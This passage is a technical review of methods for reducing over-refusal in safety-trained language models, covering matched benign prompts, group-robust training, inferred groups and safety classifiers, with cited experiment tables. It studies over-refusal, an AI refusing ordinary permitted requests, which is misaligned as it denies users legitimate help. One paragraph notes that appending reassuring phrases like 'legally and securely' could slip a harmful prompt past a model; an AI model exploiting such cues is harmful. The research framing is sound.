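Zhai and colleagues advise collecting or generating more data, which is unusually easy for refusals because a developer can write the missing prompts. A matched benign prompt is a harmless request that keeps the vocabulary of a harmful one. For example, "How do I kill the weeds by my neighbour's fence?" matches a request for help with killing the neighbour. The developer adds such prompts with helpful answers to the training data and trains on the usual loss. This is the strongest alternative to a new objective, and researchers have tested it directly on over-refusal, but they have not tested Group DRO that way.

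### Groups with no examples

Some groups are empty. In WildGuardMix, for example, no harmful answers contain a refusal. Reweighting cannot fix this, because an empty group adds nothing to the weighted loss that balancing and Group DRO minimize.

Suppose the invented dataset of 10,000 prompts lacked its 100 benign prompts with the trigger word. If each of the 4,500 harmful prompts with the word has weight $w$, the weighted share of harm among prompts with the word is

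$$P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{word}) = \frac{4500\,w}{4500\,w + 0} = 1$$

for every positive $w$. The word remains a perfect sign of harm unless the developer sets $w$ to zero, which throws away 4,500 harmful prompts. A small $w$ may still slow the learning of the shortcut. That could be why Group DRO beat resampling when Park and colleagues removed one group of coloured digits.

Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, work out when a model can infer a missing group from the others. They assume that each attribute contributes its own separate factor to the probability of an input. With intent and a trigger word as the two attributes, the missing group would follow from the other three:

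$$p(x\mid \text{benign, word}) \;\propto\; \frac{p(x\mid \text{benign, no word})\; p(x\mid \text{harmful, word})}{p(x\mid \text{harmful, no word})}$$

They also assume that every input could occur in every group, but a trigger word breaks that assumption. A prompt containing "kill" has zero probability in both groups without the word, so the right-hand side is zero divided by zero. The method might suit a looser attribute, such as an alarming tone, but for a single word it is easier to write the matched prompts.

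### Heavy weights on a few examples

If the dataset contains the 100 benign prompts, balancing gives each a weight of 25, 49 times that of a benign prompt without the word. Five passes would train the model on each of them about 125 times. It could memorize that it should answer these particular questions about Python processes and still refuse a question about weeds.

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, saw worst-group accuracy collapse in this way on image and text classifiers. They balanced classes rather than groups, so each example in the smaller class counted only about 6 times as much as one in the larger class on CelebA, and about 8 times as much on CivilComments. The advantage over unbalanced training disappeared as training continued, which they attribute to overfitting on the few examples the model saw most often. They trained for longer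 than usual, about three times the standard number of steps on CelebA, and well-tuned early stopping seemed to prevent the collapse.

Discarding data from the large groups avoids the repetition. According to *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), this works much better than upweighting small groups when a model has more parameters than it needs to fit the data. In the invented dataset, however, it would leave only 400 prompts. As a compromise, LaBonte and colleagues propose discarding part of the larger class and balancing the rest by sampling. If this were applied to groups, cutting the two largest to 1,000 prompts each would lower the rare prompts' weight from 25 to 6.5. Writing 2,400 more benign prompts with the word would lower it to 1.24 without discarding anything.

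### Harmless remnants of harmful prompts

In March 2026, Xue and colleagues published a way to build matched prompts from the harmful training prompts. They ask GPT-4o to extract the harmless events in a harmful prompt and rewrite the prompt, changing only what is necessary to remove the harm. A request for steps to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents becomes a request for steps to access a filing cabinet and retrieve documents "legally and securely". They then submit the rewritten prompt to GPT-4o and repeat the extraction if the model doesn't answer.

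An "uncensored" version of Llama 3 refused 3.6% of these remnants before safety training. After SFT on the harmful prompts plus generic instructions from the Alpaca dataset, it refused 71.4%. After SFT on the harmful prompts alone, it refused 100%.

Rewording the remnants made little difference as long as GPT-4o kept every event. The model trained with Alpaca still refused 70.6% of these reworded versions, but refusal fell to 45.4% when GPT-4o could also drop events and objects. The model therefore seems to react to the whole situation in the prompt and not just to its exact wording, so a list of alarming verbs would miss most of what triggers refusal. However, the reworded versions could still share nouns such as "filing cabinet" with the originals.

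Xue and colleagues then trained on the remnants, replacing about 22,000 Alpaca prompts with 248 matched ones. These are the results for Llama 3 with SFT.

| Test | Before safety training | With generic prompts | With matched prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal, OR-Bench hard subset | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Over-refusal, benign half of JailbreakBench | 10.0% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| Over-refusal, ordinary chat | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
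| Over-refusal, school mathematics | 0.0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Missed refusals, SORRY-Bench | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| Missed refusals, HEx-PHI | 84.6% | 0.0% | 2.1% |

Training on matched prompts did far better than the generic baseline on every measure of over-refusal, but the baseline's results are suspiciously bad. A model trained on 22,000 ordinary instructions shouldn't refuse 96% of school mathematics problems. Lu and colleagues used a similar amount of ordinary data, and their two larger models refused somewhat more than 20% of benign look-alikes. The baseline is probably not tuned ERM, so the 41-point gap on OR-Bench overstates what matching adds.

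The same comparison is more convincing with reinforcement learning, because the model trained with generic prompts refused no mathematics problems and only 6.7% of ordinary chat. It still refused 98.5% of OR-Bench's hard subset, compared with 57.1% for the model trained with matched prompts. Matched prompts also increased missed refusals more than they did with SFT, from 8.2% to 25.3% on SORRY-Bench and from 0.3% to 9.7% on HEx-PHI, which a developer might not accept.

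Another test changed only how closely the benign prompts matched the harmful ones. At least in this setup, this had a large effect on over-refusal and also changed how many harmful requests the models missed. Over-refusal on ordinary chat was 21.1% with the original remnants, 54.6% when GPT-4o could drop one element from each, and 60.3% when it could rewrite them freely. The last two rates are about as high as with Alpaca. Models trained on these looser versions missed fewer harmful requests on SORRY-Bench, at 3.5% and 4.2% compared with 8.0% for the original remnants.

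### Counting refusals by keyword

All of these figures depend on keyword matching. Xue and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot". *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared a similar keyword list with human judgements of 200 answers from 32 models. The list missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly because the models declined indirectly, but 93% of the answers it flagged were real refusals. Phrase matching did better in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), agreeing with people on 90.0% of answers to XSTest, compared with 96.3% for the WildGuard classifier.

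If keyword matching performed as badly on the model trained with matched prompts as it did on those 200 answers, the measured 59.2% would correspond to a true refusal rate of about 98%, and the benefit would almost disappear. This is unlikely, because both models learned to refuse from the same target answers, and nearly all of the other model's refusals contained a keyword. The missed refusals are harder to interpret, because keyword matching misclassifies indirect refusals as compliance and apologies followed by harmful instructions as refusals.

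### Separating matched prompts from a consistency penalty

Liu and colleagues published DeShortcut-Align in September 2026. It combines matched prompts with a consistency penalty, and they tested each part separately. To choose the words for a matched prompt, they hide one token of a harmful prompt at a time and measure how much the probability of the model's refusal changes:

$$\text{TSS}(x_i) = \left|\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t\in A}\Big(\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid \tilde X^{(i)}, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid X, y_{<t})\Big)\right|$$

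Here $X$ is the harmful prompt, $\tilde X^{(i)}$ is the same prompt with token $x_i$ hidden, and $A$ is the set of positions of the refusal's tokens $y_t$. Because the score uses an absolute value, a token that made refusal less likely can score as highly as one that made it more likely. The method averages the score over three prompt formats and keeps up to 15 tokens, but no more than half of the prompt. GPT-4o then writes a harmless prompt that must contain these tokens, and DeepSeek-R1 answers it. This gave 627 matched prompts for 1,000 harmful ones.

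The penalty targets the chat template, which is the fixed text that marks where the user's and the assistant's turns begin. Liu and colleagues block the model's attention to those markers and add a second loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(y\mid X) + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(y\mid X_{\text{cf}})$$

$X_{\text{cf}}$ is the prompt with the template hidden, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary SFT loss. In SFT, the penalty applies only to harmful prompts and trains the model to give the same refusal with and without the template. Despite its name, the penalty never compares the model's behaviour on the two versions.

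The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Over-refusal is averaged over XSTest, OKTest and FalseReject, with 100 prompts from each, and counts any answer short of full compliance. Defence is the share of harmful prompts, many of them jailbreaks, that the model did not comply with. The last column shows how many points of defence the model lost without the template.

| Training | Over-refusal | Defence | Loss without template |
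|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 48.7% | 90.2% | 12.8 |
| SFT, penalty only | 48.0% | 91.1% | 4.8 |
| SFT, matched prompts only | 28.0% | 85.9% | 14.4 |
| SFT, both | 33.7% | 86.1% | 3.6 |
| GRPO | 74.3% | 99.9% | 6.5 |
| GRPO, penalty only | 70.0% | 99.3% | 2.6 |
| GRPO, matched prompts only | 28.7% | 98.4% | 12.9 |
| GRPO, both | 31.0% | 97.1% | 3.6 |

Nearly all of the reduction in over-refusal came from the matched prompts. The penalty made refusals depend less on the template, as intended. The experiment did not test a penalty on words, which would have to compare, for instance, a request containing "kill" with the same request containing "stop".

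Adding the penalty to the matched prompts made over-refusal slightly worse in both kinds of training. With 300 test prompts, the SFT difference of 5.7 points could be due to chance. If it is real, the penalty probably caused it by adding refusal loss on harmful prompts and no loss on benign ones, which shifts training towards refusal.

In SFT, matched prompts lowered defence by 4.3 points, mostly on the WildJailbreak prompts, where it fell from 84.8% to 76.0%. In reinforcement learning, they lowered it by only 1.5 points and cut over-refusal by 46 points. However, the runs without matched prompts seem to have had no benign safety prompts, so a generic set might have produced part of the gain.

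A test with randomly chosen words partly fills this gap. Liu and colleagues built matched prompts in the same way but picked the words at random from each harmful prompt. Over-refusal fell from 48.7% to 35.3%, nearly two-thirds of the full improvement. Choosing words by sensitivity lowered it by another 7.3 points and weakened defence much less (85.9%, compared with 80.2% for random words). The random words still came from harmful prompts, so this version isn't a generic control either.

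STAR-1, an existing model trained by SFT on a small curated safety dataset, had 35.0% over-refusal and 90.7% defence in the same tests. It refused about as many benign prompts as the full SFT version of DeShortcut-Align and resisted a larger share of harmful ones. Better ordinary training data, including better answers, might therefore account for some of the apparent benefit of matched prompts.

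### Paired prompts for a safety classifier

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), published in July by Astroware AI, applies matching on a much larger scale. It describes two safety classifiers that flag harmful prompts before they reach a language model, so its results concern classification, not refusal. The developers wrote 46 policies and divided them into 2,940 subcategories, 2,416 of them under policies on harm.

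For each harmful subcategory, the developers list the words it shares with legitimate requests and the legitimate uses a classifier is most likely to confuse with it. Arson, for instance, shares "accelerant" and "pour pattern" with fire investigation. A language model then writes a harmful prompt and its benign twin in one call, keeping the topic, style and vocabulary the same and changing only the intent. The twin must take one of nine legitimate angles, such as legal, historical, journalistic or forensic. If a subcategory lacks a twin, the software stops with an error.

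The developers also add disguises such as role-play or encoded text to both harmful and harmless prompts, so that the disguise doesn't predict the label. They keep each pair, with all its variants and translations, entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data. Otherwise, a classifier could do well on a test prompt by recognizing the topic from the other prompt in its pair. The final corpus has 1.26 million prompts, of which 35% are harmful, 48% harmless but close to a harmful subcategory, and 17% ordinary. Training uses the usual cross-entropy loss.

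Across seven benchmarks, the smaller, 0.8-billion-parameter classifier wrongly flagged 4.3% of safe prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. *HaloGuard 1.0* gives the false-positive rate of the 4-billion-parameter version as 3.5% in one place and 4.7% in another. Both versions had a higher average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, than eight other open classifiers. The pairs may well have helped, but we can't tell how much from these results, because the classifiers also differ in their data, base models and policies, and the developers report no version trained without the pairs.

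The multilingual results show the risk of leaving benign prompts unmatched. In an early design, the developers translated only the harmful prompts, so the group of benign prompts in non-Latin scripts was nearly empty. The classifier then flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. Translating the benign prompts too seems to have fixed this for some languages. In the developers' own multilingual evaluation, the smaller classifier wrongly flagged 22.1% of safe English prompts and 22.5% of safe prompts in Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

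The rate was 68.5% for Indic languages and 62.7% for Southeast Asian languages. The developers attribute this to limited safety data in these languages. A shortage of benign prompts is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because near-boundary benign prompts made up 55% of the Indic data, the largest share of any language group. Error rates differed between the groups even though they were nominally matched.

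### Cues in synthetic prompts

Matched prompts can introduce a new shortcut within a single language too. If every benign version contains a phrase like "legally and securely" and no harmful prompt does, a model can learn to answer whenever it sees the phrase. An attacker could then get an answer by adding the phrase to a harmful prompt. *The Safety Operator* (2026) reports that models almost never refuse synthetic prompts with explicit protective wording, such as "Explain security measures to prevent". A model learns little about the prompts it refuses from training on prompts it already answers. The paper's own synthetic pairs instead use ambiguous, educational or narrative framings, and models refuse about 18% to 20% of the harmless prompts in those pairs.

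Liu and colleagues give GPT-4o a fixed list of safe settings, including education, fiction, cybersecurity defence and medicine. In their example, the sensitive tokens from an insider-trading prompt include "priv", from "privy", and "falls", from "windfalls". The benign version is set at an academic conference and mentions "privately held data" and "economic falls". Few users write like that, and a model could learn to recognize the stilted style or the academic setting instead of the harmless intent. Even on 150 benign prompts from the same generator, the final model refused 32.7%, down from 94.7% with plain GRPO.

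One remedy is to write harmful prompts with the same reassuring phrases and settings. Another is to test on real requests that contain the trigger word but no reassurance, such as the plain question about weeds.

### Wrong labels and filtered prompts

A generator used to write difficult benign prompts can easily produce harmful ones. The instructions in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) call for prompts that carry "some security risk and ambiguity" but are fundamentally harmless. Either the intent or the action may be harmful or ambiguous, as long as the other is harmless. A request with a bad purpose and an innocent-looking action could therefore enter the training data with a helpful answer.

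Human checking suggests such errors can be rare. An expert judged 98.7% of Liu and colleagues' matched prompts to be benign, which would leave about eight harmful ones among the 627. Those prompts had to be entirely legal and harmless, though, so the figure may not apply when the instructions ask for ambiguous prompts.

Filters catch some mistakes but also remove useful prompts. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes FakeHarm, a set of benign prompts in 18 types, such as words with two meanings, political metaphors and historical discussion. A first filter drops prompts that WildGuard judges harmful, and may drop some benign ones because they sound alarming. A second drops any prompt for which the target model produced no verified helpful answer, which excludes the prompts it refuses most consistently from training.

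*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) matches prompts by framing instead of vocabulary, using harmless requests that look like jailbreaks because of their role-play or hypothetical settings. The model answers each prompt four times, and the prompt stays in the data if at least one answer isn't a refusal. The 8-billion-parameter model refused 17.5% of the time, and 91% of the prompts were kept.

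If refusals had fallen at random, only about 0.1% of prompts would have drawn four in a row, but 9% did. Those prompts account for about half of all the refusals, so the filter removes the prompts that most need correction. Liu and colleagues avoid this loss by taking the helpful answer from another model.

### Keeping up with new trigger words

A matched set covers only the words and situations in the harmful prompts it was built from. When Xue and colleagues loosened the match by one element, most of the benefit on ordinary chat disappeared, so coverage may not extend far. New slang, attack types and policies bring harmful prompts that need their own benign versions. A list of triggers made before training may also be out of date afterwards.

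Removing one shortcut can expose another. In Liu and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, using matched prompts alone roughly doubled the drop in defence when the template was removed, from 6.5 to 12.9 points. They acknowledge that models may pick up on other patterns, such as the position of words or the style of responses. A developer would need to search for triggers again after each round of training and write new prompts for any it finds.

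### Group information without group labels

This approach still uses group labels, but they come from how the data is built. Prompts in the harmful training set are already labelled harmful, and the matched prompts are labelled benign because the generator was instructed to make them so. The attribute is the words or events that the generator must keep. Each matched prompt is therefore known to belong to the group of benign prompts with the trigger, and it usually comes with a link to its harmful counterpart, which is a pair label. Instead of labelling existing prompts, the developer specifies and checks new ones.

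Group DRO could use the same labels, but none of these studies tested it. With 627 matched prompts and 1,000 harmful ones, the groups are already similar in size, so its adaptive weights would help mainly if one group were harder to learn. A fair comparison would train both methods on the same matched prompts, because comparing Group DRO on the old data with ERM on the new data would mostly measure the effect of changing the data.

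Matched benign prompts also cover only one of the two groups that a word rule gets wrong. The other is harmful requests in innocent language. Neither refusal study added such requests to match its new benign prompts, and missed refusals rose in both. Prompts such as "How do I end my neighbour's life?" might limit that increase, but they would need the same care with cues and labels.

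## Inferring groups when nobody has labelled them

Older safety datasets and logs of user requests usually have a refusal label for each prompt but, unlike matched benign prompts, no record of which surface feature misleads the model. Several methods therefore use proxy groups, which are assigned by a model, rule or clustering method rather than by a person. The methods below assume the refusal label is correct and infer only the surface feature, so they can't correct labels that misjudge intent. Their experiments cover image and text classification, and evidence from refusals appears only in the discussion of proxies for refusal data.

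### Treating early errors as the small groups

A model that has learned the word rule makes its mistakes on the prompts that break the rule. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, turn this observation into an algorithm:

1. Train an ordinary ERM model for a limited number of passes.
2. Collect every training example that this model gets wrong. This is the error set.
3. Train a second model, repeating each example in the error set $\lambda$ times and using every other example once.

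Training of the first model has to stop early, because a network that fits every training example leaves the error set empty. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) notes that this overfitting can make the method fail. On Waterbirds, training for 40 to 60 epochs worked well, but much shorter or longer training did not.

The table shows how well the error set picked out the group on which ERM did worst.

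| Task | Worst group's share of training data | Share of the worst group that was found | Worst group's share of the error set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.2% | 87.5% | 19.1% |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 94.7% | 9.4% |
| MultiNLI | 1.0% | 67.1% | 2.2% |
| CivilComments | 0.9% | 96.9% | 7.8% |

The method's error set contains most of the worst group, but most of the examples in the set come from other groups. Some of these other examples help. Waterbirds on water follow the shortcut but belong to the rarer class, and removing them from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every example in the set with a random one from the same group lowered it by only 0.7 points, so the mix of groups matters more than the exact examples.

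These figures also imply that the error set on CivilComments was about 11% of the data, which is also the share of toxic comments. The first model may have classified nearly every comment as non-toxic, in which case repeating its errors was close to class balancing. On MultiNLI the error set was about 30% of the data, and only one in 45 of its examples came from the worst group. Refusal data with a single trigger word probably resemble MultiNLI, so worst-group examples might be just as rare in an error set for refusals. Even so, the method recovered about half of Group DRO's lead over ERM on MultiNLI.

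When a model writes answers, the developer also has to decide what counts as an error. They could sample an answer to each prompt and have a classifier judge whether it is a refusal, but the classifier's mistakes would then enter the error set.

### Wrong labels in the error set

Suppose annotators got 2% of the labels wrong in every group of the invented dataset of 10,000 prompts, and the early model decides mostly by whether the word appears. Among the correctly labelled prompts, it misjudges 80 benign ones that contain the word and 400 harmful ones that don't. It also disagrees with the recorded label on all 188 mislabelled prompts in the two large groups, where its decision is correct.

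| Prompts in the error set | Number | Recorded target | Is the target right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, with the word | 80 | Answer | Yes |
| Harmful, with the word | 90 | Answer | No |
| Harmful, without the word | 400 | Refuse | Yes |
| Benign, without the word | 98 | Refuse | No |

Overall, 28% of the upweighted set has the wrong target. The share is much higher in the half that matters for over-refusal, where 90 of the 170 prompts with the target "answer" are harmful requests.

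Each of those 170 prompts has to count about 26 times before the word stops predicting refusal. At that weight, consider a model that reads intent perfectly but can't tell which labels are wrong. The probability with which it would refuse a harmful request containing the word is

$$\frac{4410}{4410 + 26 \times 90} \approx 0.65$$

compared with 0.98 under ERM. Group DRO gave 0.63 with the same mistakes.

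It would be safer to have someone reread the prompts in the error set and check their labels. They would read 668 prompts, less than 7% of the dataset, and could correct 188 of the dataset's 200 wrong labels.

### Clusters and trees

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, look for groups in a model's hidden states instead of its errors. Their method, GEORGE, works as follows:

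1. Train an ERM model and record the activations of its second-to-last layer for every example.
2. Compress these activations to a few dimensions.
3. Cluster the examples of each class separately. An automatic measure of how well the clusters separate sets their number.
4. Train a new model with Group DRO, using the clusters as groups.

The model's prediction depends only on those activations, so if two groups of the same class had identical activations, the model would be equally accurate on both. A gap in accuracy therefore means the groups are at least partly separable.

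Partial separation between groups may not be enough for clustering to work well. GEORGE raised worst-group accuracy from 63.3% to 76.2% on Waterbirds but only from 40.3% to 53.7% on CelebA, where Group DRO with true groups reached 89.3%. Blond men made up 14% of the CelebA cluster that matched them best. When Sohoni and colleagues clustered features from a separately pretrained image model, that share rose to 93% and worst-group accuracy rose to 87.3%. Those features did worse than the original ones on the other tasks, and Sohoni and colleagues leave open how to choose between the two automatically.

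*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, June 2026) again uses the model's errors to infer groups. Its neural classification tree splits each class into an easy branch, for examples the model classified correctly, and a hard branch for the rest. It trains a separate output for each branch and can repeat the split. Unlike the methods above, it keeps the branches after training, so every prediction also indicates which branch the example resembles.

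The hard branches captured 82.2% of landbirds on water, 74.4% of waterbirds on land and 73.3% of blond men, but only 47.3% of the harder benign images in a skin-lesion dataset. Worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA, within about 3 points of Group DRO with true groups. On a digit task where ERM already scored 93.9%, the tree scored 93.7%.

A branch can capture most of a group and still contain mostly other examples. The easy branch kept only 74.2% of blond women, who outnumber blond men 16 to 1 in the training data. If the other 25.8% all went to the hard branch, blond men would make up only about 15% of it.

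Garg and colleagues also derive the share of an early model's errors that come from examples that break the shortcut:

$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

Here $\rho$ is how often the shortcut agrees with the label, and $\epsilon$ is how often the model departs from the shortcut. In the invented dataset $\rho$ is 0.94, so with correct labels the share is 76% if $\epsilon$ is 0.02 but only 20% if $\epsilon$ is 0.2. A pretrained language model that already identifies intent fairly well would often depart from the shortcut, so its errors would be a poor guide to the small groups. The paper's five benchmarks are all image tasks, and it leaves text to future work.

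### Spreading a few labels

If a developer can label the attribute on a few hundred examples, a classifier can guess it for the rest. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, keep the classifier's uncertainty instead of rounding each guess to yes or no. Their objective, PG-DRO, is

$$\min_\theta \max_{g}\left\{\frac{1}{\tilde n_g}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat Q(x_i)_g\, \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde n_g}}\right\}, \qquad \tilde n_g = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat Q(x_i)_g$$

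Here $\hat Q(x_i)_g$ is the estimated probability that example $i$ belongs to group $g$, and $\ell$ is the example's loss. The last term is the same correction for small groups that Sagawa and colleagues used. If the classifier gives a benign prompt a 70% chance of having an alarming tone, 70% of the prompt's loss counts towards the benign group with an alarming tone and 30% towards the benign group without one.

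The table compares worst-group accuracy with yes-or-no groups, before each arrow, and probabilistic groups, after it.

| Labelled examples for the classifier | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Whole validation set | 88.0% → 91.0% | 88.6% → 90.0% |
| 5% of the validation set | 87.5% → 89.2% | 87.5% → 89.4% |

On Waterbirds, 5% is about 60 images. The gains from keeping the probabilities are small, but more importantly, neither version lost much accuracy with so few labels. On text, PG-DRO scored 78.9% on MultiNLI and 73.6% on CivilComments, compared with 77.5% and 69.1% for Group DRO with true groups. The MultiNLI difference could be chance, since each score averages three runs that varied by about a point.

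For refusals, PG-DRO would be most useful for attributes that a text search can't find, such as tone or professional framing. It represents uncertainty only about the attribute, so a disputed dual-use prompt still counts as entirely harmful or entirely benign.

### Searching for the most revealing split

Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) looks for environments rather than groups. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, proceed in three steps:

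1. Train a reference model with ERM and freeze it.
2. Give every training example a probability of belonging to each of two environments, and adjust these probabilities to make the frozen model's invariance penalty as large as possible.
3. Train a new model on the resulting environments, with IRM or Group DRO.

The second step maximizes the IRMv1 penalty over the assignments $q$ instead of minimizing it over the model:

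$$\max_{q}\ \big\|\nabla_{w \mid w=1}\tilde R^e(w\cdot\Phi, q)\big\|, \qquad \tilde R^e(\Phi,q) = \frac1N\sum_i q_i(e)\,\ell(\Phi(x_i),y_i)$$

If the reference model relies on the trigger word, the best split of the invented dataset puts the 9,400 prompts that fit the word rule in one environment and the 600 that break it in the other. The word then always predicts harm correctly in the first environment and incorrectly in the second, which is the strongest possible contrast for an invariance penalty.

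On CivilComments, EIIL raised worst-group accuracy from 61.6% to 67.0%, compared with 69.8% for Group DRO with true groups. Creager and colleagues used a simplified version of EIIL here that grouped examples by whether the reference model classified them correctly, so the groups were much like those of Just Train Twice.

EIIL depends on a reference model that has learned the shortcut and little else. Creager and colleagues showed this by varying the label noise in the coloured digits. With little noise, shape predicted the label better than colour, so the reference model learned shape and EIIL failed. EIIL worked at every noise level when they built the reference model to use only colour.

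The same could happen with refusals. Suppose the reference model classifies intent correctly for 90% of prompts and doesn't use the word. EIIL would then put the 1,000 prompts it misclassifies into one environment, where its predictions of intent are always wrong. An invariance penalty would treat those predictions as an unstable signal and train the model not to use them. *Which Words a Model Fears* found that chat models already separate most harmful prompts from safe ones that share a word, so this risk is realistic.

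### Two explanations of the same data

EIIL's dependence on its reference model reflects a more general limit. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that prompts and labels alone cannot determine which signal is invariant. Their example has two equal-sized environments and two yes-or-no signals, which could stand for a reading of intent and a trigger word.

| | First process | Second process |
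|---|---|---|
| How often signal 1 matches the label | 75% in both environments | 80% in one, 70% in the other |
| How often signal 2 matches the label | 80% in one, 90% in the other | 85% in both environments |
| Invariant signal | Signal 1 | Signal 2 |

Once someone pools the environments, signal 1 matches the label 75% of the time and signal 2 matches it 85% of the time under either process. The two signals also err independently once the label is known, so every combination is equally common in both cases:

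| | Share of the pooled data |
|---|---|
| Both signals match the label | 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75% |
| Only signal 1 matches | 0.75 × 0.15 = 11.25% |
| Only signal 2 matches | 0.25 × 0.85 = 21.25% |
| Neither matches | 0.25 × 0.15 = 3.75% |

Pooled data alone can't identify which of the two processes produced them, so any rule that uses only those data to pick the invariant signal will be wrong for one of the two. The general theorem extends this to other distributions by showing that there is always another process that produces the same data but has different invariant features.

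Lin and colleagues tested this on two versions of a digit task. Shape is invariant and colour is spurious in the usual version, and the other version swaps these roles. In both tests, the spurious signal matches the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Shape is invariant | Colour is invariant |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM with the true environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

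EIIL slightly outperformed IRM on the first test, but only because it assumes that the signal ERM prefers is the spurious one, which happened to be true there. In the reversed test, ERM preferred the right signal, so the same assumption made EIIL discard it. EIIL's 67.2% on the first test is therefore not evidence that it can discover which signal is spurious.

In refusal learning, we know that the word "kill" doesn't by itself make a request harmful, but this knowledge isn't in the pooled data. A person has to supply it, and they may be unsure about a word such as "untraceable", which is partly evidence of harm.

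### Side information that settles the question

An extra variable $Z$, recorded with each example, can make the invariant features identifiable again. Lin and colleagues' method, ZIN, learns a split $\rho(Z)$ that depends only on this variable, and trains a model whose features are stable across it. They prove that this works under two main conditions, along with some technical assumptions:

$$H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v) \ \text{ for every split } \rho$$

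$$H(Y \mid X_s^k) - H(Y \mid X_s^k, \rho(Z)) \ge C > 0 \ \text{ for some split } \rho \text{, for each spurious feature } X_s^k$$

$H$ measures how uncertain the label $Y$ remains. The first condition requires that $Z$ add no information about the label beyond what the invariant features $X_v$ provide. The second requires that each spurious feature's reliability change under some split. EIIL violates the first because it can assign each example to any group, using the example's label.

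In one experiment, models had to detect smiles in photographs where gender was the misleading attribute. Without the gender labels, worst-case accuracy was 47.6% for ERM and 50.5% for EIIL. ZIN reached 47.6% with one other facial attribute as $Z$, 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. IRM with the gender labels reached 75.0%.

For refusals, $Z$ might be the product that received the request. Requests containing "kill" are probably harmful less often in a coding assistant than in general chat, which would satisfy the second condition. The first condition would fail if 5% of coding requests and 20% of chat requests were harmful, because knowing the product would then help predict harm beyond what any imperfect reading of intent provides. Resampling so that both products have the same share of harmful requests would fix this, as long as intent is equally easy to read in both.

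### Proxies for refusal data

A keyword list is the proxy that takes the least effort, but it assumes that someone knows the triggers and that they are literal words. Its main failure is that it misses everything else. In the cybersecurity competition described earlier, nearly nine in ten refusals were of prompts without a listed word.

A language model can tag phrases and situations. Xue and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract refusal triggers from harmful prompts. In the hidden states of safety-trained models, benign prompts that the models refused were closer to these triggers than benign prompts they answered. This is direct evidence from refusals that such tags capture something the models respond to, although Xue and colleagues did not use the tags as groups for a robust objective. The tagging model may have the same bias as the model in training. If it also labels intent, it may label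 a benign prompt harmful because of the word it is supposed to tag.

DeShortcut-Align uses token attribution scores to choose words for matched prompts. These scores adapt to the model as it trains and don't require a word list. However, this method treats influential tokens as misleading, even when they should influence the decision, as both "kill" and "neighbour" should in "How do I kill my neighbour?". In DeShortcut-Align's refusal training, randomly chosen words gave much of the same benefit as words chosen by attribution.

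If the developer has kept a record of each example's data source, the sources can serve as environments without further labelling. They are useful only if the link between wording and label differs between them. That link hardly differs between the two safety-classifier datasets that Feng and colleagues audited, because almost no refusals in either one have a "harmful" label, so an invariance penalty would have almost no difference to act on. At the other extreme, if one source contains only harmful prompts and another only benign ones, source gives the same information as the label.

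Clustering hidden states finds useful groups only if the largest differences within a class are the relevant ones. Xue and colleagues' distances suggest that hidden states contain information about triggers, but a clustering algorithm could instead group benign prompts by language, topic or length. A more targeted option would be to rank prompts along the harm-word direction from *Which Words a Model Fears*, separately for each intent label because harmful prompts also score higher on that direction.

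Developers do not need to infer attributes that they add themselves. Wu and colleagues put 250 harmful and 500 benign requests into the same seven formats, producing 5,250 prompts with a known format and intent. However, having exact groups did not reliably reduce over-refusal. Compared with the original models, their consistency penalty lowered refusals on OR-Bench's hard subset for Qwen but raised them by 8 to 13 points for Llama and Mistral.

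### Choosing a model without group labels

Even when groups are inferred for training, a good model still has to be selected afterwards. Just Train Twice requires choosing the length of the first run and the weight on the examples that run misclassifies, and its results depend heavily on both. When Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues chose these settings by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group validation accuracy, the final worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA.

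The labelled set can be small. On Waterbirds, 119 validation images worked as well as the full 1,199, but accuracy fell to 76.0% with about 60. Refusal learning probably needs more labelled examples, for the reasons given in the earlier calculation of validation size.

Some methods are said to need no group labels. GEORGE picks the model that does best on its worst cluster, but clusters that mix groups hide failures. On Waterbirds, the ERM model scored 76.8% on its worst cluster but 63.3% on the true worst group. Ghosal and Li report a version that assigns groups without labelled attributes and scores 89.4% on Waterbirds, but they say they chose their image models by worst-group validation accuracy, which requires group labels.

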